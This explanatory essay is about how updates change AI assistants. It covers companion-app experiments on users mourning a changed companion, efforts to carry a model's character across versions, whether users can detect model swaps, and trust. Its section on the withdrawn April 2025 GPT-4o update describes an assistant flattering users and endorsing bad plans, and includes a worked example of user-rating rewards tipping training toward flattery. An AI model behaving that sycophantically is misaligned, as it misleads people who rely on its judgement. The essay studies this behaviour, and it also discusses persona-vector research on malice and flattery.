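The researchers assigned the updates at random, so the experiments could test cause and effect, although participants only imagined the updates. In the first experiment, 320 users of companion apps read about an update that either changed nothing or changed how the companion treated them. The changed companion lost interest in deep conversation, turned down attempts to spend time together and became cold, but otherwise thought and acted as before. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original.

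Without the option to go back, mourning averaged 8 points after no change and 51 after the companion turned cold. The option lowered mourning after the cold update to 39, which was still far higher than among people whose companion had not changed. Oddly, it raised mourning from 8 to 16 when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

The second experiment, with 302 users, tested updates that made the companion more capable:

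| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language and emotion better | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users at once and loves over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

An update that improved the companion's understanding of language made it seem considerably less like the original, but participants mourned little. Users can apparently accept that an assistant has become a different one without feeling that they have lost much. Participants mourned much more when the update also damaged the relationship, even though they agreed that this companion was technically more capable too.

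De Freitas and colleagues conclude that updates cause mourning by making users feel that the original companion has gone. Their statistics fit this explanation but can't prove it, because participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page, so either answer could have influenced the other. The researchers had planned to test whether the option to go back softened mourning once people felt the companion had changed. After seeing the data, they switched to a statistical model in which the option instead made people less likely to feel that it had changed.

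The cold companion also mixes two of the standards, since it has a new tone and refuses things it used to agree to. In a further experiment, participants judged that removing erotic role play, or making the companion cold, disrupted its identity more than removing its facial expressions. Changes in how a companion treats its user therefore seem to matter more than changes in how it looks, but none of these studies compared a new sense of humour with a new habit of agreeing.

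### Four ways to change an assistant

An update can replace the model's weights and keep the context the app adds, or replace the context and keep the weights. In either case, whether the assistant is the same depends on which of the three standards is used.

Suppose a provider trains new weights to reproduce the old assistant's manner. The woman with the candle plan gets her joke and her two short paragraphs, and the app still supplies the fact about the baby. She has no reason to suspect a change until the assistant approves of something the old one would have questioned. If people judge assistants as they judge one another, this change in judgement is more serious than a change of tone. It is also much harder to see, because it shows only when a request tests the assistant's judgement, whereas a change of tone shows in every reply.

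Users judge an assistant by its replies, which can change overnight if the provider rewrites the system prompt, even when the weights stay the same. Identifying the assistant with its weights would mean that it had not changed. Luka may have done something similar in 2023, as De Freitas and colleagues mention that it might also have adjusted its filters several times after the first update. A companion that keeps saying "let's change the subject" seems different to its user whether the words come from new weights or from a filter in front of the old ones.

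Many small changes can add up to a large one. If each monthly update shortened replies by 3%, after a year they would be about 69% of their original length (0.97¹² ≈ 0.69). A daily user might never notice, while someone returning after a year away would notice at once. The assistant therefore counts as the same if each version is compared with the one before it, but not if it is compared with the version the user first got to know.

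This is close to what happens in practice. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it under the same name, all focused on personality and helpfulness. De Freitas and colleagues asked only about single updates, so their results don't show whether users mourn less when the same change is spread over several.

A user can also copy a companion's instructions and chat logs into another company's model. This keeps most of the shared history but replaces the weights. Some of the companion's manner carries over, because the instructions describe it and a model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. Values and judgement carry over least, since they depend heavily on how the new model's developer trained it. The new model may still refuse a request that the old one accepted, even if the log is full of affectionate messages.

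### What people who move their companions report

In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) studied people with AI companions. Between October and December 2025, they interviewed 13, surveyed 43 and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from the Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Most of the companions had started on ChatGPT, where GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o that August, a change that prompted the research.

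Twelve of the 13 interviewees saw the AI platform as a channel for their companion. The other said her companion was Claude itself. Participants kept detailed records of milestones, conversations and their companion's traits in services such as Google Docs, often with the companion's help. One woman saved her companion's statement about what he was, in case she needed to remind him.

After an update, participants tried to bring back the old character using these records, new instructions or "anchor words" (phrases and shared references from earlier conversations). Some moved to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Mistral's Le Chat or a model on their own computer. One participant found that her companion said the same things on Grok as before but was "maybe a little less poetic". Another accepted that his companion would be a little different after the move, because the relationship on ChatGPT had developed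 without much steering.

Participants also noticed the new model's own manner. They described Claude as nice and understanding but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o, and Grok as like a "frat-boy". This suggests that logs and instructions preserve enough for many users to recognise a companion, but not enough to hide the new model's manner. The study can't establish how often moves between models succeed, because Lee and colleagues recruited from companion communities, where people who had given up on their companions were probably underrepresented, and no one independently compared the old and new replies.

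In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found the same separation between companion and platform in a wider set of communities. The MIT Media Lab researchers used a language model to search 307,717 posts on five Reddit forums for accounts of companions that had changed or gone, then closely analysed about 800 of them. Many users saw the relationship as a triangle of themselves, the companion, and the company and model that ran it. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, referring to a companion app.

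Users who see a companion as separate from the model that produces its replies can regard it as unchanged even when those replies change completely. One described a companion as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". When replies turned generic, some concluded that they came from the stock model and not from their companion. These users tended to look for a way to get the companion back, while those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to treat it as lost.

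A small minority made no such separation. One user with several companions on GPT-4o reasoned that versions on GPT-5 would have all the old memories but "wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with", because each model is a different neural network. For this user, neither a perfect imitation of their old manner nor a complete set of logs would make them the same companions.

Copying is a problem for the majority view as well. Someone could load the same logs into both Claude and Grok. Both copies might have the old manner and remember the same first conversation, but they would then build up separate histories. They can't both be the original companion, since there are two of them, and the logs give no reason to choose one over the other. The philosopher Derek Parfit used similar cases about people to argue that strict identity matters less than which traits and memories continue.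 For assistants, too, asking which of the three standards an update meets is more useful than asking only whether the assistant is the same.

### How developers try to carry a character across versions

Developers start by writing down the character they want. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It covers conflicting instructions, risky requests and defaults for honesty, personality and style. An earlier version dealt with manner and values in separate parts, with one describing a warm, empathetic default style that could be adapted and another setting out when the model should refuse.

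Anthropic published its current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that the document should help Claude behave responsibly "given the situation it's in". Anthropic trains Claude to be good in a broad sense and to reason about what that means in different circumstances. This probably helps Claude handle situations nobody foresaw, but it may make versions less alike than fixed rules would, because two models can start from the same principle and reach different conclusions about a hard case.

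A document affects users only if training gets it into the weights. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* describes one step, in which Claude criticises and revises its own replies using the constitution's principles. Training then makes replies like the revised ones more likely. Anthropic described a related method, character training, in *Claude's Character* (2024):

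1. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that bear on a chosen trait, such as curiosity.
2. It reads a description of the trait and writes several replies to each message.
3. It ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait.
4. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings, and this model supplies scores for further training.

The same description of character traits could shape each new version of Claude. But if a new version ranks replies by how well they show a trait such as curiosity, its rankings may already differ from its predecessor's.

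Little public evidence shows how well any of this preserves a character. Anthropic states that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour but concedes that the behaviour might not always match it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that the document explains little about how Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI has gone further towards measurement with *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. These tests can detect when a model breaks the rules, but two models could score equally well and still differ in ways a user would notice, because the Spec allows more than one personality. Both companies also revise their documents, so a model that followed the latest version perfectly could still depart from the character its users know.

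Persona vectors, the directions for character traits inside a model, offer a more direct measurement. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found them in much the same way as Nghiem and colleagues found the seven trait directions for their monitor. They tested vectors for malice, flattery and making things up on two small open models. The further retraining moved a model along a vector, the more of that trait the retrained model tended to show (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

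Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent unwanted changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's flattery reading is 0.3 and the training examples contain enough flattery to raise it to 0.8. Normally, training would adjust the weights until they supplied the extra 0.5. If the developer adds 0.5 along the flattery vector during training, the weights need to change much less to fit the examples. The developer removes the addition before release, and the reading drops back towards 0.3. In the researchers' tests, the method limited shifts in the chosen traits while mostly preserving the models' general abilities.

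Developers have to choose in advance which traits to track, and a vector for flattery won't show that an assistant has lost its dry humour. Readings can also change after harmless training, as Kaplan's did. The vectors are therefore more useful for deciding where to test than for proving that an assistant has kept its character.

Some tools work through the context rather than the weights. OpenAI tells users that earlier conversations, and what they have shared about their interests and goals, can carry over to a newer model, but warns that tone or style may change. It gives no figures for how well the history carries over. Users can try to restore the old tone and style with personality settings and custom instructions. These are a partial substitute at best, because people can't easily describe everything they liked about an assistant, and the new model may follow the same instruction differently.

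### The update that flattered its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 changed the assistant's judgement far more than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore briefly had the new weights with new instructions, and their assistant changed twice within a few days.

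OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive but had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

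A small calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine that training compares two replies to the woman with the candle plan, using invented scores between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Main reward | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that the sums don't work | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With only the main reward, the honest reply scores higher than the flattering one. It still does when user ratings make up 20% of the total, by 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.68, and training starts to favour flattery. A modest change in the weighting can reverse which behaviour the model learns, even though the main reward still gives the honest reply a higher score. OpenAI did not publish the weighting it used, so outsiders can't check how closely this example resembles what happened.

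The tests missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

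The change in manner that the testers noticed may have been a sign of the change in the model's judgement. A provider that dismisses complaints about tone as a matter of taste could miss such a sign again. User ratings were especially poor evidence in this case. They had helped train the model to please people, so good ratings were hardly an independent check.

A written specification did not prevent the failure either. Before the update, The Decoder reported that the Model Spec called for the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also plans to let some volunteers try new versions early. Its two accounts contain no results from the new process.

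### When a character that users like should change

If users enjoy an assistant's manner, that is a good reason to keep it. A provider needs a strong reason to remove jokes about Mondays from someone who likes them, and a personality setting can satisfy people who want something else. OpenAI made a similar point after the rollback, saying that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

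Judgement is different because users rely on it when they can't easily check it. The woman asks about her candle business because she doesn't know whether it will work. If the assistant praises every plan, she may enjoy the conversation but lose her savings. She would like the assistant partly because she wrongly believed it would have told her about a problem. A useful test is whether she would still want a trait if she knew how it affected the advice. She would probably still want the jokes, but not the automatic praise.

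Companion users' accounts give this test some support, as some users found that less flattery improved the character without replacing it. Several of Lee and colleagues' participants described being "called out" by their companion as an important moment in the relationship, and disagreement made companions seem more authentic. One survey respondent welcomed GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

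However, a provider's judgement about what is good for users can be wrong or self-serving. Some interviewees believed that new safety restrictions existed mainly to protect AI companies from liability. An adult who knows that a companion is software, enjoys romantic role play and harms nobody might easily pass the test, yet Replika's update removed such role play for adults everywhere after a regulator raised concerns about minors. Luka later restored the feature for existing users, which suggests that a narrower change, such as stricter age checks, had been possible.

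The case for changing a trait that users like is strongest when the trait misleads or endangers people and they can't see this from the conversation. Even then, the provider can try to leave the rest of the character alone. An assistant that stops praising bad plans can still joke about them and remember the baby. This may be hard, because retraining one trait can change others, and a user who hears "no" for the first time may feel that the whole character has changed. Offering the old version back would ease that feeling, as it did in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, but it would also bring back any dangerous advice that the update was meant to stop.

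## Whether users can tell that a model has changed

Replika's users knew at once that something had changed when their companions stopped flirting. Many updates are subtler, and users have to judge from the replies alone whether the model has changed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested how well people do this with a face-recognition search tool instead of a chatbot. They swapped the model behind the tool without telling participants when, and asked whether it had changed.

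### An experiment with unannounced swaps

The researchers recruited 252 people online. Each did eight searches, starting from a portrait of someone from the American Civil War. A face-recognition model returned a ranked list of similar faces, and the participant looked for other photos of the same person. For each search, the tool randomly used one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021. Participants rated the model's accuracy from −100 to 100 after every search. From the second search on, they also said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous search.

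The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20. In the researchers' tests, the new model also found more of the true matches (76% against 54%). While comparing the two searches, participants could see the number of results, the waiting time and their own ratings for each.

Even so, they were right in only 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change in 56.98% of the cases where the model had changed and in 61.62% of the cases where it had not.

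These two rates determine how much one report of a change is worth as evidence. The likelihood ratio compares how often people report a change when there is one with how often they report it when there isn't:

0.5698 ÷ 0.6162 ≈ 0.92

A ratio of 1 would mean that a report carries no information. If the probability of a real change was 50% before one report, a ratio of 0.92 lowers it to 0.92 ÷ 1.92, or about 48%. A ratio of 3 would have raised it to 75%.

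Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at noticing changes than at recognising that nothing had changed. But the same gap would appear if people said "different" about three times in five, whether or not the model had changed, and the numbers fit that explanation well. The tool also asked participants for a verdict after every search. Someone who complains about a chatbot without being asked has presumably noticed something, so an unprompted complaint may be better evidence of a change than these answers.

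Participants seem to have based their answers on how accurate each model felt. Differences in the number of results and in waiting time did not predict those answers, even though the researchers had delayed some searches to take 12 seconds instead of three to five.

Without knowing which model they had, participants did rate the new one as more accurate, giving it an average of 34 and the old one 18. But the ratings also depended heavily on the individual search. They were about 24 points higher for each face that a participant judged to be the same person in a different pose, and about 7 points lower for each face judged to be someone else. An easy portrait could therefore make either model look good and hide the difference between them in any single comparison.

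### Changed habits without a noticed change

The swap affected what participants did, even though they couldn't detect it. With the new model, they scrolled through about 12 fewer results, finished a search about 17 seconds sooner and made one fewer side-by-side comparison. The odds that they called a pair of faces a match were 46% higher. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference, except that participants scrolled through about two more results.

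The effect on participants' performance was smaller than the gap between the models. When the results included at least one true match, participants found 62.6% of the matches with the new model and 56.1% with the old one. Their precision, the share of claimed matches that were right, was about 81% with both models. When the results contained no true match, participants wrongly accepted a similar share of faces with both models.

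The paper's summary calls this no measurable improvement, which understates the rise of 6.6 percentage points in matches found. The measure also counts only matches that the model had put in the list, so it does not reflect any faces the new model found that the old one missed altogether.

In a second study, people knew that the model had changed but not how. Ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical photos, spent two weeks switching between the same two models, labelled old and new. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

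Their theories about the difference conflicted. One user thought the new model matched eyes, ears and mouths better, while another trusted the old one to use a wider range of features. Some felt that the old model was slower, although the retrieval times were identical, and one explained that it felt slower because it returned more results. Another suspected that the new model was reading text written on the photos. People can evidently know that a model has changed without knowing how, even if they have used the old one for a long time.

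### Why months of daily use may be different

Someone who has used an assistant every day for months has much more to compare than someone who has done eight searches. Mohanty and colleagues found that people did not get better at detecting changes over the seven comparisons, but suggest that they could with longer use. An assistant also has a conversational manner that users can compare, unlike a list of faces.

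Users need far fewer replies to detect a large change in style than a small drop in accuracy. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant joked in half its replies before an update and in 5% afterwards. Someone who counted the jokes would need fewer than 20 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 85%, they would need about 700 answers from each version to detect the drop as reliably, and would have to check each one.

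Months of use should therefore help people notice a new tone far more than it helps them notice a small loss of accuracy. Daily users also face difficulties that the experiment avoided, because they rarely send the same message twice and their questions vary more than a series of portraits.

### Why an unchanged model can seem to have changed

Chance alone can produce the impression of a change. A language model gives each possible next token a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula, in which a setting called temperature, T, controls how much the choice varies:

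P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a reply can begin with "Sure", which scores 2, or "Sorry", which scores 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "Sure" is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and the probability of "Sorry" is about 27%. If a user sends the same message twice, there is about a 39% chance that the replies will begin differently. A user who gets help one day and a refusal the next could easily conclude that an update had made the assistant stricter, even though the model is the same.

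The scores also fluctuate. Providers process many users' messages in batches, and the other messages in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Successive messages may also go to different chips.

Differences between tasks can also mislead people into thinking that a model has changed. One participant in the face-recognition experiment thought a new model was taking ethnic features into account, but only the portrait had changed. Someone using an AI assistant might make a similar mistake after moving from common programming questions to questions about an unusual library.

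Expecting a change probably adds to this. The participants knew that the model might change, and they reported changes in most of the cases where it hadn't. Someone who has just read that a new version is out may also look for differences in its replies and remember the ones that seem different.

Other users' complaints can strengthen the expectation that a model has changed. If a million people each ask three questions of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, about 1,000 of them will get three wrong answers (0.1³ × 1,000,000), even though the model hasn't changed. If a few dozen describe this on a forum, readers will see many people independently reporting a decline, while the 729,000 who got three right answers have no reason to post.

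### When the complaints were right and the weights were the same

Users can also notice that an assistant has got worse but misjudge the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. All three were in the systems that run the model, and the company attributed none of the problems to retraining.

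From 5 August, some messages meant for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how traffic was shared between servers increased the share on 29 August, and it reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

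On 25 August, a configuration error began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. The third fault came from code deployed around the same time to improve how Claude selected tokens. The code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that prepares a program for a particular chip. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

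Users' reports contradicted one another, partly because the routing was "sticky". Once a message had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 16% of messages are misrouted and everyone sends ten. If each message were routed independently, about 83% of people would get at least one bad reply. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of people would get ten bad replies and the rest would get none.

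The share of requests affected also depended on where people used the model. At its peak, the routing fault affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic struggled to confirm the complaints. Its evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The early complaints looked like normal variation, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, once they had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. A steady rise in complaints was more informative than any single complaint, but it didn't identify the cause.

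In spring 2026, Claude Code had problems that Anthropic traced to reduced reasoning effort, a memory bug and a word limit. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so the symptoms people saw depended on when they used the product and which features they relied on. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks at the lower effort setting. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and their impression of this change was more accurate than the test results.

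Both cases rest on Anthropic's own accounts. They also can't show how often complaints are justified, because a company is much more likely to publish a detailed explanation when it finds a fault than when it looks and finds nothing.

### A change in behaviour or a loss of ability

"The model has got worse" can mean that it can no longer do something, which is a change in capability, or that it still can but responds differently by default, which is a change in behaviour. People can easily confuse the two, as with a well-known finding by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, cited by Chishti and colleagues, that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023.

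The measure depends on how the model presents its code, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at programming. Suppose the March version replies with only a program, and the June version puts the same program between formatting marks and adds "Here is your function". The June reply will fail if a developer's software tries to run all of it, but a person who copies just the program from a chat window will notice no loss.

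A tester could separate the two explanations by removing the extra text and running the code again, or by asking for code only. If the programs then work as well as before, the model's behaviour has changed but not its ability. If they still fail however the tester words the request, a loss of ability is more likely. The drop from 52% to 10% doesn't by itself show which explanation is right, but it would have mattered to any developer whose software relied on getting code without extra text.

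The result is also weak evidence of silent updates. Chishti and colleagues say that the drop happened without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study compared openly different versions.

In their own small trial, Chishti and colleagues found more changes of this kind between Claude models. Some models added explanations when the prompt asked for code only. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A model that writes JavaScript may still be able to write Python, so the user may only need to ask for Python more explicitly. Users who conclude that the model has become less capable may give up on a task it can still do.

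### What instruments can detect

Outside testers can detect much smaller changes than users can, because they can ask the same question repeatedly and use more of the model's output. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry far more information than the one token sampled for the reply.

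The test compares two sets of readings, perhaps from yesterday and today:

1. Send the same prompt N times in each period and record the log probabilities.
2. Average the log probability of each token within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences to get S.
4. Shuffle all the readings into two random groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups give an S at least as large.

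Suppose there are three tokens, with average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.4 yesterday and −0.7, −1.3 and −2.4 today. S is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. If only 1% of the random shuffles reach 0.17, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The researchers tried this on five small open models and 290 altered versions of them. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and it gave a higher reading for an altered model than for the original about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a multiple-choice test and 67% for a comparison of longer written replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the multiple-choice test and $146 with the written replies.

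They then checked 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three of the changes involved models with openly available weights, whose users might expect the model to stay the same. The 19 endpoints run by OpenAI showed no changes.

The researchers made the alarm much less sensitive for this live monitoring than in the laboratory. They counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was far above the endpoint's usual variation. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so an endpoint with no alarm could still have changed slightly.

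An alarm also doesn't show whether the weights changed or whether the replies got better or worse. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software handles text. Nobody outside the providers could confirm the 37 cases. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

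Most users can't run this test, because it needs an API that returns log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, returned them.

A fixed set of ordinary questions can work instead. In Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models marked 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and each newer version marked more harshly or more generously than the one before it:

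| Version change | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

These shifts show how people can miss a large change that affects them, although they aren't evidence of silent updates, because the versions had different names. When the same model marked the same essay again, its scores typically varied by about 43 points, so a student with one essay couldn't have distinguished a 45-point shift from chance. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms could have seen its average fall by 133 points and wrongly attributed the drop to its teaching.

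Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually reveal four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100 essays. Averaging reduces random variation only slowly. If the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, the average over 20 essays is uncertain by 47 ÷ √20, or about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than twice that, so it is hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 essays, the uncertainty falls to 4.7 points.

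The study is a preprint by one author, and all the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock, so some of the shifts could come from how Amazon served them. The method is still useful to ordinary users, who could save 20 questions with the assistant's answers and ask the same questions again after a suspected update. This would catch only fairly large changes, but it would avoid the confusion of comparing answers to different questions.

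### A disputed change to a dated snapshot

A silent change to a dated snapshot would be more serious than one behind an alias, because developers choose snapshots to avoid silent changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) claims to have found such a change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o.

In the experiment, another model answered questions in one of 11 styles, such as working step by step or using analogies, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer beat one in a standard style. Winning styles became more likely in later rounds. Liu then measured how much training on one type of task changed which styles were favoured on another, with 0 meaning no effect. In May 2026, eight runs gave an average of 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same settings all gave exactly 0. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation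 was a silent update.

The two sets of results clearly differ, but a fault in the experiment would explain this better than a difference in the judges' preferences. The program chose styles at random, so even a judge with very different preferences should have produced small variations between runs. Eight results of exactly zero suggest instead that the program had stopped receiving or reading GPT-4o's verdicts, which would have left the styles unchanged. In the same paper, Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, which had zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a "data artifact".

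Liu also reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, api2d, rather than directly through OpenAI, and api2d could have failed or supplied a different model. The effect came back at full strength on 27 June, when Liu used the same snapshot through another intermediary, DMXAPI. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to undo the change within weeks or serve different versions to the two intermediaries. The paper also describes the DMXAPI run as a completed test of the official API but says elsewhere that no such test took place.

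Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in this snapshot between June and December 2025. That makes OpenAI's record look better, but it doesn't rule out an update in May or June 2026. Hourly log-probability readings taken directly from OpenAI during those weeks would have been much stronger evidence of whether the snapshot changed.

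## What changes do to trust and attachment

Users who don't notice an update will probably keep trusting the assistant as before, even if it has become less reliable. Those who do notice may start to doubt its answers, lose confidence in the company that runs it, or miss the assistant they knew, though not always all three.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system where it is reliable and not where it isn't. A person can trust a system a great deal and still be badly calibrated. Trust in the provider means expecting the company to run the service competently, be open about what it changes and consider the people who depend on it. Attachment is a bond with a particular assistant, so an equally capable replacement would not satisfy the user.

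### How one update can pull them apart

In a hypothetical example, a retired man asks an assistant 100 questions a year about his medicines and chats with it in the evenings. The old version answers every medical question confidently and gets 80 right. He accepts every answer, so his reliance on it is misplaced in the other 20 cases.

The new version is right 85 times. It also tells him to ask a pharmacist about 15 of the questions, including 12 that it gets wrong. He follows that advice and accepts the other 85 answers:

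| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts the answer | 82 | 3 |
| He asks a pharmacist | 3 | 12 |

His reliance now matches the assistant's reliability in 82 + 12 = 94 cases, up from 80. He accepts fewer answers than before, but his trust is better calibrated.

Suppose the same update also made the assistant brisk and formal in the evenings, and the company never mentioned it. He misses the old assistant, and when he learns what happened, he wonders what else the company has changed. The update gave him better medical advice but damaged his attachment to the assistant and his trust in the company.

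The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made the assistant more flattering and its advice worse, so some users may have become more attached to it when they had less reason to rely on it.

Attachment to an assistant and trust in its provider are easy to confuse because the provider controls what the assistant is. Lange argues in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that a relationship with an AI companion always involves a third party, the company, and so lacks conditions that the norms of personal relationships depend on. The company can change the companion overnight, which no outside company could do to a human friend. Because the company is a separate party, a user can stay attached to the companion while losing all trust in the company.

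### The argument against unannounced change

A silent update is a change that affects users and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The case against silent updates has four premises:

1. Users form expectations about a system from their experience of it.
2. It is reasonable for them to act on those expectations.
3. A change they don't know about makes some of the expectations false.
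4. They then rely on the system where they shouldn't, or stop relying on it where they could safely have continued.

The conclusion that providers should tell users about changes also depends on an unstated assumption that doing so would help users avoid these mistakes.

Hatherley (2025) defends much of this argument in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. In one of his examples, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different one. She can't assume the newer answer is better, and the usual tools for explaining a model's output don't help her because they cover only the current version. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity.

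People form expectations from experience, as the players in Bansal and colleagues' game did, but those expectations can be rough. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) showed people 15 predictions that repeated three simple patterns. Afterwards, only 98 of 361 participants correctly answered all three questions about those patterns. Months of use probably teach people more than 15 examples do, but a user with only a vague idea of where an assistant is reliable still has less to lose from an update than one who knows this precisely.

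Acting on experience is reasonable because most users have little else to go on. A provider could object that everyone knows AI services change, so anyone who relies on last month's experience is taking a known risk. But users can't judge the size of that risk. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of question and would be right only 60% of the time after a bad update. If there is a 5% chance that such an update has happened, the user can expect this accuracy:

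0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 0.93

If the chance is 50%, the expected accuracy falls to about 0.78. Users who are never told about updates can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Routinely updating models without telling users therefore makes users' past experience less useful, even in months when the model doesn't change.

Hatherley also considers whether the argument holds AI to a double standard, since human experts change their advice without announcing it. He replies that unexplained changes by people cause trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. He adds that an expert can explain a change of mind, and that one AI system can affect millions of decisions at once.

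His point about explanations needs some adjustment for chat assistants, which will readily answer if a user asks why the advice has changed. But a new model has no record of the calculations behind the old model's answer, so its explanation may be invented.

Some hidden changes make users' expectations false, but many don't affect anything users rely on. Expectations can also become false when nobody updates the model. In another of Hatherley's examples, wealthier people move into the area around a hospital, so its patients no longer resemble those in the training data and the system becomes less accurate. A silent update that corrected for this would keep the doctors' expectations true. An announced change makes the same expectations false as a hidden one would, but users may hear about it before they act on those expectations.

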